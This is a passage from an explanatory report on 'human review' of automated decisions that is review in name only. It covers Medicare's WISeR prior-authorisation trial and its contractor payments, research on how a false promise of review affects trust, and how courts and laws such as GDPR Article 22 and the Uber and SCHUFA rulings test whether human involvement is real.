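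The table shows how much this matters, using 10,000 refusals by two imaginary insurers. Patients of insurer A appeal 0.2 per cent of refusals, the national figure for 2021, and win nine in ten appeals. Patients of insurer B appeal about one in five refusals and win about 80 per cent of appeals. These figures match those for prior authorisation in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, according to a congressional committee chair's statement that ProPublica reported in 2023.

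| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 20 | 2,000 |
| Refusals reversed | 18 | 1,600 |
| Refusals upheld | 2 | 400 |
| Refusals nobody appealed | 9,980 | 8,000 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | 0.18% | 16% |
| Highest possible share of wrong refusals | 99.98% | 96% |

The lowest share is correct if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, and the highest is correct if every one was wrong. Both also depend on every appeal having reached the correct result. Insurer A's 90 per cent reversal rate is therefore almost no evidence about its other refusals. Insurer B has a lower reversal rate, but more of its refusals are definitely wrong.

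Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make the reversal rate higher than the share of all refusals that were wrong. But many people with good cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know they can. Insurers also decide some appeals wrongly, as Cigna did when it first upheld its refusal of van Terheyden's claim. And an insurer may reverse a correct refusal because the patient's doctor has sent new records or because the claim is too small to be worth contesting.

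nH Predict estimates a length of stay, so measuring its accuracy means comparing its predictions with how long patients turned out to need care, including patients whose care the insurer never cut short. Even a perfect count of wrong refusals would not give the tool's error rate. If the tool predicts 20 days, the patient needs 21, and an employee ends the coverage after 14, the refusal is wrong even though the prediction was only one day off.

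The 90 per cent reversal rate on appeal is more informative about the review. If UnitedHealth's clinicians decided each case, they made or let through the refusals that were later overturned. Appealed refusals may not be typical, so such a high rate is a good reason to check a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed. Michigan's unemployment agency avoided much of this sampling problem by re-examining fraud findings that people had never appealed.

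### The promise in Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. That changed in six states on 1 January 2026, when a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) points out that CMS announced the trial within days of celebrating the private insurers' 2025 pledge. Private technology companies review requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

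CMS has reason to expect savings from the WISeR model. In the notice that set it up, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025), CMS cited evidence that earlier, more limited uses of prior authorisation had significantly reduced Medicare's spending on the services concerned. WISeR changes who checks a request against Medicare's coverage rules and when, but not the rules themselves.

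CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* makes a fairly specific promise of human review. An appropriately licensed clinician must conduct a medical review of every "non-affirmation", the programme's term for refusing a request. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. If a doctor treats the patient without requesting approval first, a clinician reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

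The detailed rules leave some gaps. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires the clinician to "confirm" that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria, which suggests that the company may already intend to refuse it. The guide sets a three-day deadline for a normal decision but no minimum time for the clinician to spend on it. A company can also dismiss a request without medical review if certain details are missing or invalid. A dismissal is not technically a refusal, but it still leaves the patient without approval.

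### How the contractors earn money

WISeR pays its contractors for refusals. When a company refuses a request, CMS estimates how much Medicare saved and gives the company a share:

payment = average cost of the treatment × (1 − refusal rate in 2025) × 25% × quality multiplier

Subtracting the 2025 refusal rate prevents the company from earning money for savings that Medicare's existing contractors were already making. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 per cent, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

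For example, a treatment might cost Medicare an average of $1,000, and existing contractors might have refused 10 per cent of claims for it in 2025. The new contractor would receive 25 per cent of $900, or $225, for a refusal and nothing for an approval. With the worst quality score, it would still receive $202.50 for a refusal.

CMS has some safeguards against wrongful refusals. A company earns nothing from a refusal if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days, and it must return the money if an appeal succeeds later. It must also pay to review every resubmission, and CMS can withhold its payments or remove it from the programme. These rules discourage refusals that a doctor is likely to contest, but do much less to discourage others. If doctors and patients overturned half of a company's wrong refusals for this treatment, the company would still earn an average of $112.50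 per wrong refusal, before the cost of handling resubmissions.

This means that the reviewer who is supposed to protect the patient works for a company that gains from a refusal, but it does not prove that clinicians refuse necessary care to make money for their employer. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that Medicare's regular contractors, by contrast, are paid for the cost of their reviews. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that CMS's notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress.

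### What the WISeR records show

Most of the public evidence about the contractors comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced about 1,000 pages of CMS records that EFF obtained. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. This is a reason to look closely at Virtix, but the right refusal rate depends on how many requests met Medicare's rules.

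A high approval rate would not have proved careful review either. About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not ready and that the company would automatically approve every request until it was. Automatic approvals did not break the promise of human review, because WISeR requires a clinician only for refusals.

CMS did supervise the contractors. Hanson describes letters from the first three months in which CMS confronted four of the six. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, and took "full responsibility" for the backlog. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. It said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. CMS asked Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.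 The released records included no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

These letters show delays and poor communication, but they don't show that clinicians failed to review refusals. Still, a patient who gets a blank letter, or none, can't tell whether a clinician considered the case. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Senator Maria Cantwell's office published a survey of 16 Washington State hospitals, in which hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two.

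The best data on the programme's effects come from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country using electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the six states received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted treatments. The differences were largest in the first three months. Use of other services did not change significantly, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), so a general decline in the use of health care is a less likely explanation.

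The study could not determine whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, and it could not separate refusals from delays or from cases in which doctors decided not to submit a request. It therefore cannot show how well the clinicians did their job. To measure that, CMS would have to publish how often the clinicians approved requests that the software had marked for refusal, and how many of their refusals an independent doctor would uphold. CMS says it regularly audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's criteria, but the figures that EFF and Hanson describe cover volumes, delays and refusals, and include neither of these rates.

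In June 2026 Democrats in Congress also asked CMS for more data on the WISeR trial (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The following month the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to end the trial. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had already approved a bill to bar federal funding for it, but the bill stalled. A temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 has kept the trial running.

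## What happens to trust and legitimacy when the gap is revealed

People often learn years later, from a journalist, a lawsuit or a public inquiry, that nobody properly reviewed their case. By then the false promise of review may already have harmed them. According to Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, a false appearance of human involvement deprives individuals of a real chance to contest decisions and prevents the public from judging whether it wants the automation at all.

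They call the apparent human a "bait-and-switch" because this person reassures people but cannot help them. Someone refused help with the rent might spend weeks writing to an official who has no power over the decision, when it would be more useful to challenge the software or correct its data. The lost time can matter legally. Randall Rentsch learned from a news article how Cigna had handled his claims, and by then it was too late to bring part of his case.

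The public can also be misled when software makes decisions that a clerk only appears to make. Voters who knew this might want the agency to automate openly or to give the decisions back to people. In some settings they might even choose to keep the human appearance, such as a robot that comforts elderly patients by behaving like a human carer. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues regard this as a political choice, which people cannot make well if they misunderstand the options. They may also demand the wrong remedy, such as better training for officials when software is producing the harsh refusals.

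Revealing the gap can begin to undo both harms, since applicants learn what to challenge and voters learn what they have been paying for. Losing trust isn't necessarily bad. If the reviewers only clicked a button, people had trusted the review too much. Distrust is harmful when people give up benefits they are entitled to, ignore correct decisions or stop believing organisations that review their cases properly.

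### Whether the lie matters more than the mistake

A false promise of human review will probably do more damage than no promise. Giving people a say usually makes a procedure seem fairer to them, but this depends on whether they think anyone is listening. Psychologists call it "pseudo voice" when the decision-maker never intends to consider what people say. In a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation, the opportunity to speak up did less to encourage employees to do so if they thought their manager ignored what they said. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams.

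An applicant who sends payslips to a reviewer who never opens them is in much the same position as those employees. If applicants react similarly, they will send less evidence and appeal less often, and the agency may mistake their silence for satisfaction. But the survey covered one organisation at one time, so it cannot establish causation. The 14 managers who answered the same questions also reported ignoring their staff slightly more than the staff reported being ignored, which hints that people may not notice pseudo voice.

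Dishonesty may also damage trust more than incompetence does. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains this by what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes perform badly, so one poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence. But people tend to assume that an honest person would not cheat in any situation, so they treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty. Applicants might therefore excuse a reviewer who missed a wrong refusal as having had a bad day, but they would probably not excuse an agency that knowingly told them somebody had read their files when nobody had.

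Reviewing appeals in name only could be especially damaging. Marketing researchers call a failed attempt to correct a mistake a "double deviation". In four experiments covering different kinds of services, Basso and Pizzutti (2016) found that a double deviation deepened the loss of trust caused by the original mistake. Something similar happens when software wrongly refuses an applicant and an official then rejects the appeal without reading it.

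On the other hand, people may care mainly about whether the decision was right. In three experiments, participants received advice on loans, X-ray scans or chemical containers from a human expert, an AI system or simpler software. They generally trusted the human most, but were no more forgiving of the human's obvious mistakes than of a machine's. When they imagined being assessed themselves, they tended to prefer some form of software to the human. People with such preferences might not be upset to learn that software had decided their case, as long as the decision was correct, and others might be angry only briefly.

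Schweitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, separated the effect of a lie from that of the bad behaviour that usually accompanies it. Participants played seven rounds of a money game with an unseen partner. In each round they could take some money for themselves or pass it to the partner, who could return part of a larger sum. The researchers had invented the partner and showed everyone the same returns, which were nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants who kept the money still saw what the partner would have returned.

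Before each of the first two rounds, some participants received a handwritten message in which the partner promised to return $12, and the others received no message. Before the third round, the partner apologised, promised to return $9 every time, did both or did neither.

According to the abstract of *Promises and Lies*, consistent good behaviour could restore trust among participants who had not received the false messages. Trust never fully recovered among those who had, even after an apology, a new promise and consistent good behaviour. "It's okay to screw me over, but don't deceive me as well", Bradlow, one of the researchers, said of the result to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication.

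This is the best evidence here that a false promise is worse than no promise, because both groups saw identical behaviour. By analogy, if two agencies wrongly refused the same number of people and then corrected their mistakes, the one that had promised human review would regain less trust.

The analogy has limits. The experiment lasted an hour and a half, and the researchers estimated long-term trust from four rounds of recovery, so "never" is a strong word. The partner had also told two direct lies about a specific sum of money, whereas a promise of human review is usually vaguer, and an applicant may have barely noticed it.

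### Learning that officials only rubber-stamp

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) comes much closer to an applicant's situation. It analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the UK who were asked to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail. For each service, participants read one of five descriptions. In one, humans did most of the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes. In another, an AI system brought benefits such as faster decisions. The other three began with the same benefits and added a problem.

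In one example, a person officially had to approve every tax or welfare decision, but staff cuts had left too few officials to do this properly, so they approved most of the AI system's decisions without real review. The AI system also handled the first stage of any objection, and people had to go through a difficult further procedure to reach a human. The government had lost the expertise to work without AI, and nobody could explain how the AI system reached its decisions.

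Participants then rated their trust in the government from 1 to 7. The table gives the average for the two services in which officials rubber-stamped the decisions.

| Description | Trust after reading about tax | Trust after reading about welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do most of the work | 3.31 | 2.97 |
| AI system brings benefits | 3.72 | 3.64 |
| Officials rubber-stamp its decisions, and objections rarely reach a human | 2.74 | 2.77 |
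| Government has lost the expertise to work without it | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| Nobody can explain its decisions | 2.66 | 2.57 |

Trust was almost one point lower when participants read about rubber-stamping and blocked objections than when they read only about the AI system's benefits. Compared with humans doing the work, trust fell by 0.57 points for tax but only 0.20 for welfare, and the welfare difference could be due to chance. Participants already had little trust in the government when they read about human welfare officials, and that description mentioned delays that caused hardship. Some may have thought a fast AI system with nominal review was hardly worse.

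The effect on people's sense of control was clearer. Participants also rated how strongly they felt that important decisions were slipping out of human or democratic control, again from 1 to 7. The description with rubber-stamping raised this rating by 1.44 points for tax and 1.14 for welfare, compared with humans doing the work. So people who learn that human review of welfare decisions is only nominal may feel considerably more powerless, even if they trust the government about as much as before.

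The experiment cannot show that the false appearance of review caused these reactions. The description combined nominal review with blocked objections, and either could have lowered trust. It also used loaded language, and the tax version ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". More importantly, the description of an AI system that nobody could explain lowered trust at least as much without mentioning a reviewer, so participants may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general.

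An earlier trial of the descriptions on 301 people is consistent with this. Participants' belief that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision fell by an average of 0.90 points after they read about rubber-stamping. But the descriptions of lost expertise and unexplained decisions also lowered this belief, by 0.69 and 0.80 points. All three problems apparently made participants feel that they had no recourse.

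Participants also read about the official requirement and its failure at the same time, so nobody had relied on a promise before learning that it was false. None of the descriptions openly stated that software decided without human review, so the experiment cannot compare a false promise of review with an honest admission that there was none.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

A direct test would need people to rely on a promise first. For example, researchers could invite 1,800 people to write a short application for a real £5 bonus. They would tell 600 that software alone would decide and promise the other 1,200 that a person would check every decision. A person would check the decisions for half of the 1,200 and only click a button for the rest. The researchers would give each of the three groups the same mix of correct and wrong decisions.

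Afterwards, the researchers would tell every participant how the organisation had decided and whether the decision was correct. They would ask participants how much they trusted the organisation, then let them spend ten minutes on an appeal or apply for a second bonus from it. The researchers would learn more from these choices than from a rating, because the choices would take participants time.

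If the lie itself damages trust, participants who received a false promise should trust the organisation less than those who knew from the start that software would decide, even when the decision was correct. If only mistakes matter, the two groups should react alike, and trust should fall only after wrong decisions. If people forget, any difference should have faded by the time the researchers contact them again a month later.

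The researchers would have to lie to some participants, as in the money game, and explain the deception at the end. Losing £5 is also far less serious than losing a home, so the experiment could show whether a false promise has a separate effect, but not how large that effect would be for people in serious need.

### What the Australian and Dutch scandals can show

The public scandals had far higher stakes, but they make it harder to separate the effects of hidden automation from those of wrong decisions. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare people in four situations.

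| | The decision was correct | The decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person properly reviewed it | No failure | Effect of the mistake |
| People wrongly believed that a person had reviewed it | Effect of the hidden automation | Both effects together |

Robodebt is a poor test of how a broken promise of review affects trust, because the Australian Government had not clearly promised to check each debt. The scheme's best-known victims were also subject to both automation and wrong debts. If they trusted the government less than other Australians did, the reason might have been that nobody had checked their debts, that the debts were wrong or that the government kept defending the scheme.

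National surveys of trust would have the same problem and others. Robodebt's averaging system ended a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic began, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal during it. If trust changed between surveys taken before and after either event, the pandemic could explain more of the change than the event did. In the Netherlands, people were also reacting to discrimination and ruinous repayments, which would have been outrageous even if officials had selected every family by hand.

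Comparisons within the scandals would be more useful. In Australia, staff who applied the new approach by hand often made the same mistakes the software later made. Researchers could compare people who received wrong debts from staff with people who received them from the online system. Since the mistakes were similar, a difference in trust between the groups would be better evidence of the effect of automation. But the staff were following instructions rather than reviewing properly, and many recipients may not have known who or what had calculated their debt.

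Researchers could make the opposite comparison in Michigan. When the state's unemployment agency first re-examined fraud findings that its computer had made alone, it upheld 1,462 of them. Researchers could compare the people accused in those findings with people whose accusations had involved staff and were also upheld on re-examination. This would come closer to measuring how people react to automation when the decision stands, though people who committed fraud may be unwilling to answer a survey about trust.

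A small number of complaints doesn't prove that people trust an agency, because those who have given up on it may stop complaining. Payments don't prove that people accept a debt as legitimate either. Michigan took money directly from wages and tax refunds, so people paid whatever they thought of the accusation.

### How organisations respond

Organisations accused of nominal review often begin by denying it. Cigna disputed the reporting on PxDx, and Australian ministers defended Robodebt for almost three years. Research on individuals suggests denial can work. In two studies by Kim and colleagues, apologies repaired trust better than denials when the accusation was about competence, but denials worked better when it was about integrity. Fuoli and colleagues note that later experiments on trust between individuals have found the same pattern.

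An apology admits guilt, and when the offence is dishonesty, that admission may damage trust more than the expression of regret repairs it. A denial leaves room for doubt. But Kim and colleagues also found that when evidence of guilt appeared later, an apology had repaired trust better than a denial. Denial is therefore risky for an organisation whose computers record how long reviewers spend on each case, because courts and public inquiries can force it to hand over those records.

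Some organisations redefine review instead, as Cigna did when it argued in court that doctors who used its system had made the decisions themselves. This response falls between an apology and a denial, so experiments that compare those two are a poor guide to how the public will react to it. People who understood "review" in its ordinary sense may conclude that the organisation chose the word to mislead them.

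Blaming staff makes an organisation's failure look like individual incompetence, as when Detroit's police chief criticised investigators for sloppy work. An apology may be enough if the public accepts this explanation, but the explanation may look like another deception if people later learn that reviewers had only a few seconds for each case.

An organisation can also stop using the system or bring back the reviewers, as Michigan and Australia eventually did. In a review of research on apologies by organisations, Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi report that people find apologies more sincere when they mention a change in procedure. They also report that apologies help less after a moral failure than after poor performance, so new procedures may not fully repair the damage if the public thinks the organisation lied.

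Trust may also be harder to regain after a broken promise of human review than in the money game, where participants regained it by watching the partner return $9 round after round. Applicants cannot watch a restored reviewer at work, and Michigan's claimants had only the agency's assurance that employees were now checking. An agency that has just lost the public's trust over its reviewers is then asking people to believe another statement about them. It might do better with improvements people can notice, such as letters that address their own evidence or a telephone line to somebody who can change the decision.

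Money may not repair trust. Basso and Pizzutti found that after a failed attempt to fix a problem, financial compensation was less effective than an apology or a promise that the problem would not happen again. Much of what Michigan and Australia refunded was money they should never have taken. Customers of a hotel or bank can go elsewhere, while benefit claimants have to deal with the same agency again, so the experiments may be a poor guide to what would satisfy claimants. Refunds are still necessary even if they don't restore trust.

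The order of these steps may also matter. Michigan apologised only after the unemployment agency's own figures had shown that most of the computer's accusations were wrong. An apology made then may look like a response to being caught, as may one from a company that has lost in court. Organisations that discover a gap themselves are better placed, because they can reveal it, apologise and describe the new procedure at the same time. But they must be willing to risk lawsuits and criticism over something that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

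### Whether distrust spreads to honest promises

An honest agency and a dishonest one can send applicants identically worded promises of human review. People who learn that one agency's promise was false therefore have a reason to doubt every other agency's promises, including the true ones.

The American experiment on fairness allows a rough estimate of how much an agency could lose if applicants doubt its promise of human review. Participants rated a procedure 0.56 points higher when an official analysed every case than when a computer decided alone. If applicants think there is a 90 per cent chance that an agency's promise is true, the promise might raise their rating by about 0.50 points. If scandals elsewhere lower their estimate to 40 per cent, the gain would be only about 0.22 points, although the agency would still be paying for the same reviewers. The real loss could be larger, since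 applicants may think worse of an agency they suspect of lying than of one that openly lets a computer decide.

Some evidence suggests that distrust spreads beyond the office responsible. When Wuttke and colleagues described problems in a single service, participants' trust in the country's government as a whole fell. This does not show that people would stop believing another agency or a private insurer. Because each participant read about all three services in random order, the data might help to show whether distrust carries over from one service to another. It would have done so if people who had just read about rubber-stamped tax returns gave lower ratings after a favourable description of AI in welfare than people who had not.

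Accusations can also hurt organisations that have done nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people readily believed unproven allegations, and note that the accused often has to prove its innocence. A hospital or housing office that reviews every case properly could face suspicion merely because it uses software similar to that of an organisation in the news.

But a scandal might also help honest organisations stand out. Someone who has read about doctors refusing 50 claims in ten seconds may pay more attention to an insurer that names its reviewer, explains what the reviewer read and gives a number to call. Distrust may therefore be less likely to spread if honest organisations offer something that dishonest ones would find hard to copy.

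## How laws and courts decide whether human review is real

Applicants can't inspect a reviewer's work, but judges and regulators can demand evidence of it. They often have reason to, because many laws apply different rules to a decision if a person took a real part in it. An organisation that claims human review may avoid a ban, an audit or a duty to explain itself.

### Why the word "solely" matters

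Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

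An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

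Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a housing office's software refuses an application by itself, the office needs one of the three exceptions and has to explain the software's logic. If an official really makes the decision with the software's help, Article 22 does not apply. The applicant still has other rights, such as correcting wrong data, but may lose the ones designed for automated decisions. If nobody checked, an office could avoid its obligations under Article 22 by pretending that an official decides.

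### The "token gesture" test

Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. The Working Party, the joint advisory body of European data protection regulators, published the draft guidelines before the GDPR took effect and adopted the final version in February 2018.

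Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who cannot make exceptions would lack that authority. Cigna's doctors, who by their own account signed refusals without opening the files, would not meet the standard for considering the data.

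Human review is hardest to classify when the reviewer has some power over the decision but does not assess the case from scratch. The draft guidelines distinguished a person who decides on a loan using an automatically produced profile from an algorithm that decides and sends out the result "without any meaningful human input". Privacy International (2017) welcomed the ban on fabricating human involvement but asked the regulators to strengthen this distinction. A loan officer who reads only the profile could fit either description, depending on whether the officer ever disagrees with it.

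### Uber's risk team

The best-known case applying the test involves four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. Uber called the decisions final. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them without meaningful human involvement.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's reply that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. The company said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. According to the law firm De Clercq, both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and a district court in Amsterdam accepted on the basis of this explanation that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

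As described, this procedure would satisfy much of the regulators' test. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the employees had done, and it found nothing to show that their role was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Several facts counted against Uber. The risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, and there was no sign that it had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. Uber's messages to them contained only general accusations. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that the court also considered Uber's privacy statement, in which the company told users that it made automated decisions to deactivate people it identified as fraudsters, although it denied this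 in court.

Uber lost because it had not shown that the employees' work made a difference, although only Uber had the records. The court did not establish that the employees had ignored the files. The ruling therefore helps people who suspect that a review is nominal but cannot prove it. A company that really reviews its cases could respond with records of how often its team rejected a fraud signal.

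The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Looking for an interview makes sense because drivers know whether one took place. But an interview is imperfect evidence, since an employee can listen to a driver and still do whatever the software recommends.

The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold information about its fraud detection, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The ADCU, the drivers' union, says that Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for withholding the explanation, not for describing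 a symbolic review as a real one.

In the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, the driver who got an interview had no right to the explanation that the other three received. People may need to know how an algorithm works even if someone properly reviews its results, because the reviewer may have relied heavily on it.

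### SCHUFA and decisions made earlier

In the Uber case, the court examined the role of the people at the end of the process. Eight months later, the EU's highest court considered whether a decision could already have been made before such people became involved.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

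A court in Wiesbaden saw that this could leave OQ unable to get an explanation of the score from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because SCHUFA was not the one deciding, and the lender could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore asked whether the score itself could count as the decision.

The CJEU (2023) held that producing a score counts as automated decision-making under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that it did not matter whether people at the banks were involved, since they nearly always followed the score.

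The judgment added to the "token gesture" test by allowing courts to consider the pattern of outcomes as well as the reviewer's powers. A bank employee may have full authority to approve a loan and still refuse almost everybody with a low score. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had argued that in such cases the score predetermines the result and the bank's own step is purely formal. Biber says Pikamäe focused on how the score affects people, who are in practice refused as soon as they are scored.

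It also makes the company that supplies the score responsible. If a housing office bought risk scores from a vendor and almost always refused applicants with bad scores, the vendor could not simply refer rejected applicants to the office. This removes one of the easiest ways to use human review to avoid responsibility, which is to have the reviewer work for a different organisation.

But "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A bank that follows low scores in 99 per cent of cases is probably covered, while one that follows them in 70 per cent might not be. Close agreement is also only a warning sign that human review isn't real, because careful loan officers would seldom disagree with an accurate score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the least obvious part of the case was whether a score can be a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders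 used scores. Another court would need similar evidence about the organisation in its own case. The Austrian court that ruled for the employment service in 2025 had no such evidence, because the service had never used its algorithm nationwide.

### The rules in December 2026

Some newer laws apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to claim that someone was. Others apply whether or not a person was involved, or require human involvement.

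| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an organisation gains from real human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force since 2018 | The prohibition does not apply, unless an earlier score was the real decision |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | It does not have to offer the special safeguards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Postponed, for uses such as hiring, to December 2027 | Little, since the duties apply even if a person decides |
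| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | The rules do not apply |
| California's SB 1120 on health insurers | In force since January 2025 | Nothing extra, since a clinician must decide |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | It may avoid an audit |

### Britain's new definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, and the profiling requirement raises a similar question.

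The Act also changed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided they inform people about the decision and allow them to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

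Privacy campaigners opposed the relaxation because it allows more decisions without human involvement, but it could make organisations more honest. An employer that once had to claim human involvement to stay within the law can now admit that software rejects applicants and offer human review to those who object. That may be cheaper than meaningfully reviewing every application. But the employer can still avoid these safeguards by claiming that a recruiter took part.

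In guidance written before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office warned that the safeguards "cannot be token gestures" and that the reviewer must be able to change the decision. The regulator consulted on new guidance in 2026. The Act also lets ministers specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. They could set a demanding standard or declare a weak form of review sufficient.

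In its report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called existing law "patchy and confused" and criticised AI developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It recommended a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. According to Crick, the committee also wants high-risk systems to need approval before use.

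In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that people should know when AI is being used in decisions that affect them. Such a rule would go further than the present safeguards, which apply only when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. An applicant who knew that an official had used AI could at least ask how the official had used it.

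The government had until 14 November to reply. In the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which Open Rights Group published on 1 December, campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister that the government had missed the deadline. The committee's proposals remain recommendations, so the 2025 Act still sets the rules for a British applicant.

### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties whether or not a decision was solely automated. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, understand a system's limits, and disregard, override or stop it where appropriate. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the procedure Uber described, except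 that the Act requires two separate checks.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, and to tell individuals when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Metikoš warned in 2023 that the proposed Act gave people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final version added one, and it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. An organisation could not avoid these obligations just by adding a reviewer.

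A system used for one of the listed purposes may still avoid the high-risk category if it only does preparatory work, or if it checks a decision a person has already made and does not replace or influence that decision without proper human review. The supplier first assesses whether the exception applies. However, a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, which should prevent most scoring tools from using the exception.

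These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 and the two court rulings remain the main European protection against nominal review.

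### California's three conditions

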